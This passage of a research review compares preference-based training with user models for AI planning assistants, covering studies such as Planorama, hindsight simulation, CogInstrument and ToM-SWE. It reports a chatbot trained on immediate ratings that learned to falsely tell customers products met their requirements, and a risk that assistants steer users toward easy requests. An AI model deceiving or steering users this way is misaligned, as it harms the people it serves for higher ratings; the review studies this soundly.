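*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out a risk with rewards that depend on context in this way. A system that adds up its rewards across contexts gains by moving people into contexts where high scores are easy to get. A travel assistant might talk the organiser out of a difficult request, such as a house for six by the sea, and into one it can easily satisfy. Tan, Carroll and colleagues still consider context-dependent rewards adequate for systems whose scope is limited enough.

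### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, whose first author also led the work on CLIPS, is a broad philosophical review that reports no experiments and deliberately keeps each argument short. It mainly argues that AI systems should not be aligned with preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

A preference only orders two options. Predicting how someone's preferences extend to options they have never seen, in a way they would endorse, also requires knowing their reasons. Tan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as cost and comfort, then weighs these evaluations against one another in a way that depends on the situation, and finally chooses. A reward model fitted to choices has data on only the last stage. In the hotel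 example, a smaller group changes the first organiser's evaluation of cost but not the second organiser's evaluation of luxury.

The middle stage may also fail to produce an ordering. Someone deciding between a poor democracy and a rich country without political freedom may think neither is better, but also not think they are equally good. A single score per option cannot represent this. If the Lisbon friends are torn between cooking together in the house and eating out from two double rooms, their votes may split evenly, and the formula would then give both options the same score. If the options really were equally good, a €10 discount on the rooms should make the friends prefer them, but it need not if the options are incomparable.

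Preferences also change as people learn and reflect, and people's errors are often systematic. Tan and colleagues suggest treating many errors as the result of people sensibly limiting the time and attention they give to a decision. A choice made after long thought would then be stronger evidence of what someone wants than a hasty one. They think this assumption may avoid the problem of distinguishing what people want from the mistakes they make, but they offer no proof.

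Tan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standards of its role instead of with preferences. For a general assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best option. It also puts the person's values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict. It still has to learn each user's preferences, and they suggest using structured models of human decision-making, such as CLIPS, as its theory of mind.

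They add that much preference training already works roughly this way, whatever its developers call it. The people who compare answers often judge which one follows the instructions better or is more truthful, rather than which they would enjoy as users, so their choices are data about a standard.

The argument is weakest for everyday planning, as the review acknowledges. It lists travel planning, along with grocery shopping and maths homework, among the narrow contexts where people often know how to weigh their values against each other, so a single score can represent what they want. But a traveller who knows how to weigh price against comfort may still not know whether a plan will deliver either.

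### The case for comparisons

Comparisons have practical advantages that no user model yet matches. They scale because a judgement takes little time and the same question works for a trip, a study schedule or a change to software. The developer does not need to list a person's possible goals in advance, as CLIPS requires, or work out what one person believes about the system. The method assumes noisy rationality but otherwise needs no theory of mind.

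Comparisons also capture judgements that people cannot explain. A traveller may recognise which of two itineraries feels rushed without being able to say how many stops are too many. A user model built from stated reasons would miss this judgement, and a system that pressed for a reason might get an invented one. A reward model can learn such judgements from thousands of choices alone.

All of this depends on people being able to recognise the better answer when they see it. For plans, an experimenter can check.

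### A test with 600 plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built an interface called Planorama to measure which plans people preferred and which ones helped them. They used 150 maths and 150 trivia questions, all multi-step. To answer one of the trivia questions, a person has to identify the performer of "Wrecking Ball", then the performer's spouse, then the spouse's country of citizenship, and finally the number of stars on that country's flag. A mistake about the performer would spoil every later step.

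Four language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama 3 405B, wrote two plans for each question, 600 in all. The plans described the steps without revealing any answers. The researchers corrected faulty questions and checked the plans by hand.

The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums. In the main procedure, a participant read a question and two plans for answering it, then chose the plan more likely to help them answer accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The interface then assigned one of the plans at random and showed it one step at a time. Participants had 180 seconds per question, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. About a third of participants made no comparisons and did about as well as the others, so comparing the plans first seems to have had little effect on performance. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388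 attempts to carry out a plan.

Averaging the results for each plan would be misleading, because one plan might happen to go to stronger solvers. The same person could not try both plans either, since they would know the answer after the first. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the skill of test-takers together. They treated each combination of a question and a plan as an exam item:

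P(correct at first try) = σ(γ(skill − difficulty))

The factor γ describes how sharply the item separates strong from weak solvers. For correct answers, the model also uses the time taken, which rises with difficulty and falls with skill. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with lower difficulty is more helpful.

In an invented example, solvers with a skill of 1 are right 80 per cent of the time with plan A, and solvers with a skill of −1 are right 50 per cent of the time with plan B. Plan A has the higher raw accuracy, but with γ at 1, the difficulty is −0.39 for A and −1 for B. A person with a skill of 0 would be right 60 per cent of the time with A and 73 per cent with B, so B is the better plan.

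Balepur and colleagues then checked how often various signals matched the more helpful plan of each pair. The signals included the participants' majority preference, GPT-4o's judgement of which plan would help people more, and scores from six reward models that ranked well on a standard test. They also gave the plans to an agent, a version of GPT-4o that carried out the steps with similar tools, and recorded which plan helped it more.

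| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of the GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models, lowest to highest | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and every signal was right less than 63 per cent of the time. With 150 pairs in each subject, guessing would score between about 42 and 58 per cent in 19 out of 20 such studies. Participants' preferences are therefore statistically indistinguishable from guesses in both subjects. Their true accuracy could be as high as about 60 per cent in maths and 64 per cent in trivia, given the same margin.

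The reward models agreed better with participants' preferences than with which plans helped participants. The difference was clearest in trivia, where the models matched the preferred plan in 60 to 66 per cent of pairs. They did worse than guessing at picking the plan that helped the GPT-4o agent.

Plans were assigned at random, so some participants received the plan they had chosen and others the one they had passed over. Accuracy and speed were mostly similar in the two cases. The result therefore probably didn't arise because each participant picked the plan that suited them and the majority vote hid this. Personalised preference training would probably not have closed the gap.

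Some of the gap may be due to noise in the measure of helpfulness. Each plan had about seven attempts on average, which is few for deciding which of two similar plans is better. Balepur and colleagues found clear differences in accuracy and time between the better and worse plans of each pair, but they had sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce some difference even between equally good plans. If the plans in some pairs hardly differed, nobody could have reliably predicted the winner. The choice of measure mattered in one case. Participants' preferences picked the better maths plan in 61 per cent of pairs when the researchers ranked plans by solving time alone, but in 50 per cent when they ranked them by accuracy alone. People may have had some idea which maths plan would be quicker but no idea which would lead to the right answer.

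### Why people preferred the less helpful plan

In 129 of the 300 pairs, most participants preferred the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues read all of these pairs and describe several patterns. Their explanations are interpretations, since they did not ask participants why they preferred a plan.

Some plans failed in ways that were hard to foresee. For one question, participants had to name the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. They preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

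Other plans had appealing wording. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan was to find his "major films" and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". Participants preferred the second, which led five of them to the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. Everyone who used the first plan answered correctly, compared with 67 per cent of those who used the second. For a maths question, all participants chose a neatly structured plan that gave a wrong answer over a correct one that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

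Participants also tended to prefer familiar methods. In one problem, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots in each, and the task was to find her average number of three-point shots per game. Most participants preferred the plan that added up the points for the whole season and divided at the end. The other plan began by dividing 345 by 15, which gives 23 points a game. Subtracting 14 points for the free throws and two-point shots leaves 9, or three three-point shots. Accuracy was 100 per cent with this plan and 30 per cent with the familiar one.

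A statistical analysis of all the pairs supports part of this account. Participants tended to prefer shorter plans, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Such surface features explained 12 per cent of the variation in preferences for maths plans, but none of the variation in how helpful those plans were. In trivia, they explained 14 per cent of the variation in preferences and 5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. Shorter trivia plans did help more, so brevity was a reasonable cue there.

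Checking the plans for errors would not have been enough to find the helpful ones. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, some by people and some by the GPT-4o agent. In most, the steps were correct but the person or agent carried them out badly. One participant, asked to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", counted six letters instead of seven. Whether a step leads to such mistakes depends on the person following it as well as on the text, and a reader comparing two plans has little chance to observe this.

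### How far the result reaches

Planorama tests preferences, and no system in it built a user model. The experiment shows that there is room for user models to improve results, but not that they would. The researchers also supplied the goal and fixed the correct answer in advance, so nobody had to find out what the participant wanted, which is the purpose of a user model. Travellers choosing between itineraries know things about their own tastes that no answer key contains, so preferences may be more informative about trips than about trivia. But those preferences may also be less informative, because travellers wait months to find out whether a plan worked and rarely learn how the alternative would have gone.

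Language models from 2024 wrote the plans, and GPT-4o, which served as judge and agent, also dates from that year. Newer models might write plans with fewer traps or judge them better. The pairs were also hard to compare because both plans usually looked sound. Some of the experiment's attention checks paired a plan with a clearly incorrect one, and only seven people failed any attention check. People can evidently reject a clearly bad plan, and comparisons remain useful for training models not to write such plans.

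Balepur and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on memory aids for students and the other on coding assistants for programmers, which found that what users prefer can differ from what helps them. Neither study was about plans, so they make a general problem more plausible but don't confirm the figures for plans. Liang and colleagues provide more evidence in an experiment on shopping advice, which also tests a remedy.

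### Feedback after the outcome

Planorama's participants had to judge plans before trying them. Liang and colleagues argue that such predictions do more harm when developers train on them, because an answer can change what the user expects. A chatbot that makes a purchase sound better than it is gets a higher rating at the end of the conversation, so training rewards exaggeration. The misleading 2 points in the earlier itinerary example came from a fixed feature of the layout, whereas a language model in training can learn to produce more of whatever misleads people.

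Their remedy, hindsight simulation, keeps the comparisons and the formula but changes what the judge knows. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model acting as a world model predicts the outcome. The judge then compares two conversations after seeing the predicted outcome of each. The prediction may be wrong, but it does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

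Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the remaining error. If the judge sees N steps of what follows, the difference in value that drives the choice is off by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ). Here γ is each step's weight relative to the one before it (not the γ of item response theory), and R is the range of possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the limit is 9 when the judge sees nothing beyond the conversation, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after thirty. A plan whose faults appear late therefore needs a long simulation. The proof assumes a noisily rational judge, so hindsight corrects what the judge knows but not any bias in how they weigh it.

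In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot had the full product details. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the judge and the world model, and the researchers trained two smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task. They scored each customer's outcome from −1 to 1. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

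When trained with immediate feedback, one version of Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale that also runs from −1 to 1, but its customers' actual benefit fell to −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products met their requirement when they did not. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, so the method can work with a fairly poor world model.

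Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of training, using Llama-3-8B, on 200 people, each of whom received a shopping scenario and a requirement.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

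Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots about equally, although one was much worse for them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with how well people did. This is the same kind of failure as in Planorama, but with a different task and with ratings of a conversation instead of comparisons between plans.

The immediate-feedback chatbot may be a weak baseline, however. Its simulated judge read only the conversations, and a judge who could also see the product details would have caught the false claims without any simulation. The participants did not spend their own money or choose their own requirements. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated judge always agreed with the majority of 30 people about which of two shops was better, but that choice was probably easier than choosing between two sound itineraries.

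Hindsight can also miss better options that the user never learns about. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable model, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, because the simulation revealed only whether the purchased product met that requirement. The Lisbon friends could likewise come home pleased with their house and never learn that two double rooms would have saved each of them €225. Showing the judge every option solves this problem in a shop with three products, but a trip has too many possible versions to list.

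Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the situation. Other researchers have tried a related approach, training on the results of whole conversations with simulated users. Balepur and colleagues favour feedback from people who have used a plan, but note that it is expensive and hard to define for tasks without a correct answer. They suggest collecting it for selected cases and improving the agents that stand in for people. They also warn against training for helpfulness alone, because what people like still matters.

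A simulation of the outcome also has to predict what a particular person will do with a plan and how they will feel about the result. In Liang and colleagues' work, customers had a stated requirement and some also wanted to pay less, so the simulation could treat everyone with the same instructions alike. Liang and colleagues name personalised user models as future work, since people can value the same outcome differently. For the two organisers whose groups have shrunk to four, a simulated stay in the plain hotel should leave the first regretful and the second satisfied. The simulation can produce that difference only if it includes their reasons for choosing the hotel.

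## Experiments in which users see and correct a graph of their own reasoning

The two organisers' reasons for choosing the plain hotel would be easier to record while they were still planning. Wang and colleagues built CogInstrument to do this. It draws a graph of the user's reasoning next to an ordinary chat, and the user can correct the graph as well as reply in words.

### From messages to a graph

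A language model searches each message for concepts, the smallest pieces of meaning that play a part in the user's reasoning. It labels each one as a belief, a constraint, a preference or a fact. In the Lisbon request, "six people" is a fact, "€3,000" a constraint and "a house" a preference. If the organiser adds that the old trams are always full, that is a belief, which may be false.

The language model also proposes links between concepts. An enable link means one concept makes another possible without settling it, as when a hire car lets travellers stay outside the city. A constraint link narrows the options, as when a group of six rules out a single hotel room. A determine link fixes the choice. In an example from the paper, a woman planning a family weekend mentions her husband's back pain. The system asks whether they should still go camping, and her answer creates a determine link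 from the back pain to a hotel.

Graphs proposed by a language model tend to be unstable. The same concept may appear twice, or links may change from one message to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore use a conventional program to control what enters the graph. It treats concepts and links as provisional until further messages support them, and gives less weight to evidence that comes only from the assistant's replies.

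CogInstrument also removes any loop among its three kinds of link by deleting the loop's weakest link. Suppose the organiser says that the house will use up most of the budget, and later that the group will give up the house if money runs short. The first remark produces a link from the house to the budget and the second produces one back, so the program deletes the weaker one. Without loops, a change spreads through the graph in one direction and then stops, which makes updating simple.

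But both of the organiser's remarks were true. If the program deletes the arrow from the budget to the house, the system will no longer reconsider the house when the budget is cut. Wang and colleagues accept that people's reasoning can contain loops, but excluded them from the graph for practical reasons. Conflicts between concepts, such as a tight budget and expensive tastes, have a separate kind of link that the program does not delete, so the user can still see them.

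### What enters the user model, and what the system asks

CogInstrument stores the user's reasoning in a user model, separate from the plan. If the assistant suggests a day in Sintra, the suggestion goes into the draft plan, labelled as the assistant's. It enters the user model only if the organiser confirms it. Without this rule, the assistant could later treat its own idea as the organiser's wish and arrange the rest of the trip around it. The rule works only if people confirm with care, because an organiser who approves everything to save time will fill the user model with the assistant's ideas.

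Many of the proposed links are guesses, and few users would put up with a question about each. CogInstrument therefore computes a score for each uncertain piece of reasoning:

score = a × uncertainty + b × centrality + c × (1 − evidence) + d × transfer risk

Centrality measures how important a piece is to the graph's structure, and evidence measures how well the conversation supports it. Transfer risk is the danger that reasoning carried over from an earlier task does not fit the new one. Wang and colleagues set the weights a to d in pilot tests. The system asks at most one question a turn, about the piece with the highest score, and only if that score exceeds a threshold.

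In an invented example, all four weights are 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5. The link from "six people" to "a house" has an uncertainty of 0.8, a centrality of 0.9, evidence of 0.2 and no transfer risk, so it scores 0.63. The link from "rain" to "museums" has a higher uncertainty, 0.9, but little else depends on it, so its centrality is only 0.1. With evidence of 0.3, it scores 0.43. Only the first link passes the threshold, so the system asks about the house and leaves the museums for later.

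The system can ask the user to confirm a reason directly ("Do you want a house because of the group's size?"), pose a counterfactual ("Would four people still want a house?"), or check whether one concept matters only because of another ("Do the travel dates matter only because they affect the price?").

If the organiser answers that the friends want to cook together, the system weakens the link from group size to the house and adds one from cooking to the house. When two friends drop out, the house stays in the plan. But the graph still contains a total of €3,000, because nobody has told the system that this was the sum of six personal limits of €500. Finding that out would require another question in another turn.

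The score is a rule of thumb and does not estimate how much an answer would change the plan. If the house cost only €100 a night, four friends would probably book it whatever their reason, but the question about it would score just as high.

When the user changes their mind, CogInstrument makes small local updates itself and shows larger ones as a proposed change to the graph. In the family weekend example, a forecast of heavy rain undermines all the outdoor activities, so the system marks them as out of date and proposes indoor ones. The woman deletes an aquarium that is too far away, then approves the rest.

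### Patterns that carry over to other tasks

Wang and colleagues call a reusable piece of reasoning a motif. It consists of at least two concepts joined by at least one link, and it stores the pattern without the particular answer. In their budget motif, the user compares each option's cost with a limit and drops any option that exceeds it, whether the options are hotels, restaurants or transport. Other motifs cover trade-offs, steps that must come in a certain order, and choices that depend on a condition such as the weather.

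At the start of a new task, the system offers motifs from earlier tasks, which the user can adopt, change or reject. If the Lisbon organiser later plans a weekend for a sports club, the system might again suggest that the group needs a house with a kitchen. The organiser could reject this because the club eats out, but keep the rule that the total budget is the sum of what each person can afford.

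### A study with twelve experienced users

Wang and colleagues tested CogInstrument with 12 people aged 21 to 28, all of whom had used language models at least weekly for a year or more. Each person planned two trips (a weekend in Hong Kong, then a trip to Paris for three people) and drew up two personal plans (one for fitness, then one for study). Half of the participants used CogInstrument for the trips and a plain chat for the personal plans, and the other half did the reverse.

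Each task took ten minutes. Midway, the researcher introduced three conflicting constraints. In the Hong Kong task, the budget shrank, the participant now had to avoid crowds, and a companion joined who preferred nature to city walks. Both systems used GPT-5.3 with the same instructions and access to task information, and the researchers cleared the conversation before the second task in each pair. Participants then rated each system from 1 to 7 on 17 statements.

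| Part of the questionnaire | Plain chat | CogInstrument | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency grounding (the system understands the user's reasons and uses them) | 2.89 | 5.97 | < .001 |
| Reasoning externalisation (the user can express and see their reasoning) | 3.10 | 6.00 | < .001 |
| Revision coherence (changes of mind are easy to follow through) | 3.09 | 5.77 | < .001 |
| Trust and control | 3.25 | 5.71 | < .001 |
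| Diagnosis clarity (the user can tell what went wrong) | 4.25 | 5.89 | .009 |
| Transfer to the second task | 3.62 | 5.29 | .014 |
| All 17 statements | 3.34 | 5.80 | < .001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if people really rated the two systems alike. With 12 people, the test that Wang and colleagues used can give a value below .001 only if at least 11 of them rated the same system higher, so the higher ratings did not come from just a few enthusiasts.

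In interviews, one participant said the system understood her better after she changed a link from "constraint" to "support". Another said that correcting one node saved her from interrupting the assistant and explaining everything again. Some participants typed nearly all their corrections instead of editing the graph, but still used it to check whether the assistant was following their priorities.

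### What the ratings measure

The researchers wrote the questionnaire themselves, and several statements describe features that only CogInstrument has. One is "I was able to see the dependencies among different ideas". A plain chat doesn't display dependencies, so it was bound to score badly on it. Another is about whether using the system felt different from simply stating goals to a language model. Agreement counts towards "trust and control", although a system can feel different without deserving trust.

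The statements on transfer were about how the first task's reasoning carried over to the second. The plain chat had no means of carrying it over, yet it scored 3.62, its second-highest rating. Participants may have given it credit for what they remembered themselves, or chosen a middling answer because the statements hardly applied.

The plain chat also lacked extraction, the graph, editing and transfer, so the ratings could reflect any of the four. They could also reflect the novelty of the interface, which Wang and colleagues mention as a possible influence. A chat that listed the user's reasons in ordinary sentences might have scored nearly as well.

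Nobody measured whether the plans were better. Participants summarised their final plan at the end of each task, so judges who did not know which system a person had used could have checked whether the Hong Kong plan fitted the smaller budget, avoided crowds and included some nature. This check matters because, in Planorama, participants' preferences did not predict which plans would help them.

Wang and colleagues also did not measure how accurately the system extracted concepts and links, which makes some of the most favourable comments hard to interpret. One participant described a "moment of recognition" when the graph linked her choice of location to an interest in history. Another said that the canvas had "clarified and even strengthened" her thinking. The system may have found reasons these participants already had, or suggested plausible ones that they then adopted. To distinguish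 the two, researchers would need a record of participants' reasons from before they saw the graph.

The paper's discussion states that overall usability and satisfaction increased, but scores on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the two systems (p = 1.000). A sample of 12 is too small to establish that the systems were equally usable, but the result does not support the claim that usability increased.

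### Showing the user's goals

Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler display in *OnGoal*. Their system extracts a list of the user's goals from a chat and merges new goals with old ones. After each reply, a language model judges whether the reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal, and coloured icons show the result. Wang and colleagues criticise such lists for leaving out how the goals depend on one another.

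Twenty people, ten per interface, used a language model to write an article for two imaginary bosses. One boss wanted conversational language and storytelling, and the other wanted formal language and evidence. Both interfaces showed all six goals, but the plain one showed no evaluations of them. The researchers switched off the controls for editing goals in both interfaces, so the study tested the benefit of seeing goals evaluated but not of correcting them.

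People with the full display reported lower mental demand, 2.7 against 3.9 without it, and less effort in reviewing the conversation. They also rated the replies higher for meeting their goals, 4.5 out of 5 against 4.1. However, the system counted that the replies confirmed an average of 3.7 of the six goals with the display and 3.8 without it. This count is doubtful, because users rated the accuracy of the system's evaluations only 2.9 out of 5.

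The display also influenced people's judgement. One participant had decided that the text did not meet a goal, but changed their mind after reading the system's evidence. Another complained, "I was fighting the LLM for what I wanted." Some of the changed judgements were probably correct, since the system can point to a passage that a reader missed. But the same influence would be more troubling in CogInstrument, where the display concerns the user's own reasons and there is no text to check them against.

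*IntentFlow* (Yoonsu Kim and colleagues, 2025) also covers writing tasks. In a comparison with 12 people, users of the system reported less mental effort and a stronger sense of control. According to the interaction logs, they shifted from correcting errors after they appeared to refining the stated intentions in advance. This is useful in planning too, because a late correction can undo several earlier steps. However, the results may not carry over from writing to trips, because a goal such as "use a formal tone" applies to a whole text, whereas the Lisbon budget depends on who is coming and where they stay.

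### Showing how the model understands the task

Users can also correct a language model's interpretation of their request, without any record of their reasons. *NeuroSync* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets people who can barely program do this when they use a language model to write code. Before producing the final code, it draws a graph of the tasks it has inferred and how they connect, next to a tree of the user's intentions. If someone asks for a program that collects web articles, the graph might show that the program will download the text but skip the pictures. The user can add the missing step without reading any code.

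Twelve postgraduate students each completed one programming task with NeuroSync and one with a version that had a chat and commented code but no graph. One task was to collect the content of a web article, and the other to transcribe a recording and pick out keywords. NeuroSync scored higher on all seven statements of a questionnaire written for the study, averaging 5.75 to 6.67 out of 7, against 3.08 to 4.58 for the other version. The smallest difference was in how easy the system was to learn (5.75 against 4.58), and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051).

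Zhang and colleagues also measured completion times and the number of requests to the language model, and they report that NeuroSync made coding more efficient. A facilitator checked each result against completion criteria, so participants could not finish just because they felt satisfied. The CogInstrument study had no such check. But an assistant's plan for a program is easier to judge than a plan for a holiday, because people can check whether the program collects the article.

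The study leaves unclear how much editing the graph helps, because Zhang and colleagues chose not to test a version that users could see but not edit. They had designed the two functions to work together. They also trained small language models to extract the graph faster, and the best one's results very closely matched those of the slower method it had learned from. This comparison measures how faithfully the small model copies the slower method, but both graphs could still misrepresent what the user meant.

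### A dependency graph that users never see

The best evidence on plan quality comes from *PlanTogether* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a system that hides its graph from users. It helps people who know their own trade but not AI to plan an AI application before they consult an expert. A used-car dealer, for example, might want a program that stops the business from overpaying for cars.

PlanTogether's graph contains 58 questions and 327 links, which the researchers drew by hand from a planning workbook and a list of what AI experts need to know. A link means that the answer to one question helps with another. The system uses the links to choose which question to ask next and to suggest answers based on earlier ones. For example, once the dealer has said that the goal is to avoid overpaying, the system can suggest profit margin as a measure of success.

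Eighteen people spent three hours planning an application of their own. Nine used the full PlanTogether system, and the other nine had the same questions and a chatbot but no graph-based help or overview of the plan. Nine AI experts then rated six plans each, without knowing which system had produced them. The median rating for overall quality was 4 out of 5 with PlanTogether and 3 without it (p = .032). The medians were 3 and 2 for how readily an expert could act on the plan (p = .045), and 4 and 3 for how well it reflected the person's professional knowledge (p = .014).

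These p-values are probably too low. The reported test statistics are too large for a comparison of 18 plans and fit a comparison of all 54 ratings, which treats each rating as if it came from a separate plan. But three experts' ratings of the same plan are not independent evidence about the system. Two of the three results are already close to the .05 threshold, so a test that accounted for the shared plans might not find a significant difference.

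The experts also judged the plans on paper, and nobody built the applications. But they had built such applications with clients before, so they were better able to foresee problems than someone choosing between two unfamiliar plans.

If the improvement is real, it supports using dependencies in planning more than showing them to users. It also provides little evidence about modelling an individual, because PlanTogether starts with the same graph for everyone. Starting with a shared graph works for AI projects, where experts know in advance which answers they will need. Someone could draw a similar graph for trips, but it would not contain the Lisbon friends' wish to cook together.

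### The effort of checking and correcting

Kim, Jeong and colleagues hid the graph because people in their pilot tests often found graphs unfamiliar and overwhelming. But seven participants in *From Intention to Text* (2026), a study of a tool for setting goals in academic writing, wanted more structure on the screen. They stressed the value of seeing how their goals fit into a hierarchy and thought this could reduce overload. These preferences may depend on the size of the graph. NeuroSync collapses the parts of its graph that a change does not affect, so the user has less to check.

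CogInstrument increased mental demand (p = .041), although the overall workload score did not differ significantly (p = .507). Wang and colleagues interpret the extra demand as productive effort to understand the task. They did not test whether anyone understood the task better, so it could just as well be the effort of operating an unfamiliar interface. The increase is also uncertain, because mental demand is one of six workload ratings and testing all six makes a false positive more likely. One participant called the system "high-threshold, high-reward", and less experienced users may find it even harder to start using.

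OnGoal's display reduced mental demand, perhaps because it directed people to the relevant parts of a long text and did not require them to examine their own reasoning. But the two studies used different tasks, so the displays may not have caused the difference.

Whether checking the graph is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how long its mistakes would otherwise take to fix. Before building NeuroSync, Zhang and colleagues examined real coding conversations from six people, which averaged about 16 rounds. If a user spent 20 seconds checking a graph in each round, that would add a little over five minutes to a conversation of average length. The graph would have to prevent about three two-minute corrections to make up for that time. A system could reduce the time spent checking by showing the graph only when an important link changes.

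Users also have to notice the mistakes. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested this with 12 people who planned applications in their own fields and had to accept or reject each suggestion. Of 128 suggestions, 25 were faulty, and people revised or rejected 23 of those, including every one that contradicted the rest of their plan. They accepted the other two, which fit the plan but did not answer the question.

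This is encouraging for user models, but a wrong reason may be harder to notice than a wrong answer. A link in which the Lisbon friends want a hotel would contradict what the organiser said, but one in which they want a house because there are six of them would not, so the organiser might well approve it without remembering the kitchen.

### Whether the graph adds anything to the plan

None of these studies compared showing users a graph of their reasoning with showing them the assistant's plan, and in many cases showing the plan would be enough. If the revised Lisbon plan charges each of the four friends €375 for the house, the organiser can see the price and object. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users can edit a language model assistant's step-by-step plan before the assistant carries it out, without also having to check a model of their own reasoning.

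The graph should help most when the assistant makes the right plan for the wrong reason. Suppose the assistant keeps the house because it assumes that four people need the space, but the friends want it for its kitchen. Both reasons lead to the same plan, but if the house becomes unavailable, the assistant might replace it with another large house that has only a microwave, although a small flat with a good kitchen would suit the friends better. If the organiser had seen the assumed reason in the graph, they could have corrected it earlier.

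A sentence in the plan, such as "I kept the house because there are four of you", could serve the same purpose. The organiser could correct it by typing a reply, without learning to read a graph. Sentences probably work well when there are three or four separate reasons to explain. A graph may be better when a dozen reasons affect one another, because the user can follow a change from one decision to the next.

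An experiment could compare four versions of the same assistant: one that shows only the plan, one that also lists the reasons it assumes the user has, one that shows those reasons in a graph, and one that lets users edit the graph. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the assistant's own plan. It uses two versions with similar interfaces that differ mainly in whether users can comment on selected parts of the plan and change its overall structure.

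The experimenters would also need a way to score the plans. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon with too little time for every activity. Each goal had a numerical value, so the researchers could score any plan. But the researchers assigned the goals, so participants had no private reasons for the system to infer. To test user models, experimenters could instead ask participants to write down their own limits, wishes and reasons before the session, without showing them to the assistant. Judges could score the final plans against these notes. The experimenters could also use the notes to count how many of the graph's links were correct and how many of the reasons people confirmed had not occurred to them before.

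## Tests with simulated users and simulated tasks

Experiments in which participants write down their private reasons before planning are slow and expensive, and participants who plan the same trip twice remember the first attempt. A simulated user starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the same simulated user can try an assistant with a user model and one without. Tests with simulated users can also be much larger, covering 500 tasks, while the studies of graphs and goal displays had 12 to 20 participants each.

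The designer of a simulated test decides which facts the assistant lacks and what it has to do to get them. These choices make the scoring exact, but they may also unintentionally determine how much a user model will help.

### A partner agent that keeps notes on the user

Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs on their own, usually start each session without any record of earlier ones. An agent asked for a web scraper may therefore miss that the developer named a favourite library last month. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, gave such an agent a partner that only models the user.

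The partner agent keeps notes at three levels. The lowest holds full transcripts of past sessions. The middle holds an analysis of each session, covering what the developer was trying to do and which preferences the messages revealed. The top holds a single profile of the developer, which might record that they write tests first, want short replies and prefer to answer questions before work starts.

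During a session, the coding agent decides when to consult its partner, and sends it a question and the conversation so far. The partner always sees the profile and can look up details in the lower levels before it replies with suggestions and a confidence score. After the session, the partner analyses the new transcript and updates the profile. The coding agent can therefore concentrate on the code without having to read the whole history.

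Zhou and colleagues tested the pair on two sets of 500 tasks, both from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems which an agent solves if its repaired program passes a fixed set of tests. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) created the first set by making the problem descriptions incomplete. It found that agents performed up to 74 per cent better when they could interact with the user.

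For the second set, Zhou and colleagues added simulated users with histories. They derived 15 profiles from 453 sessions that real developers had agreed to share. Each profile had a communication style, a list of coding preferences and 20 earlier sessions. The agent received a casual request and could consult the history or question the simulated user.

| Tasks solved | Coding agent alone | With the partner agent |
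|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tasks | 51.9% | 63.4% |
| Tasks with user histories, according to the abstract | 18.1% | 59.7% |
| Tasks with user histories, according to the introduction | 13.5% | 57.4% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the tasks with histories and does not explain why. The gain is 42 points in one set and 44 in the other.

### How a profile can help a program pass its tests

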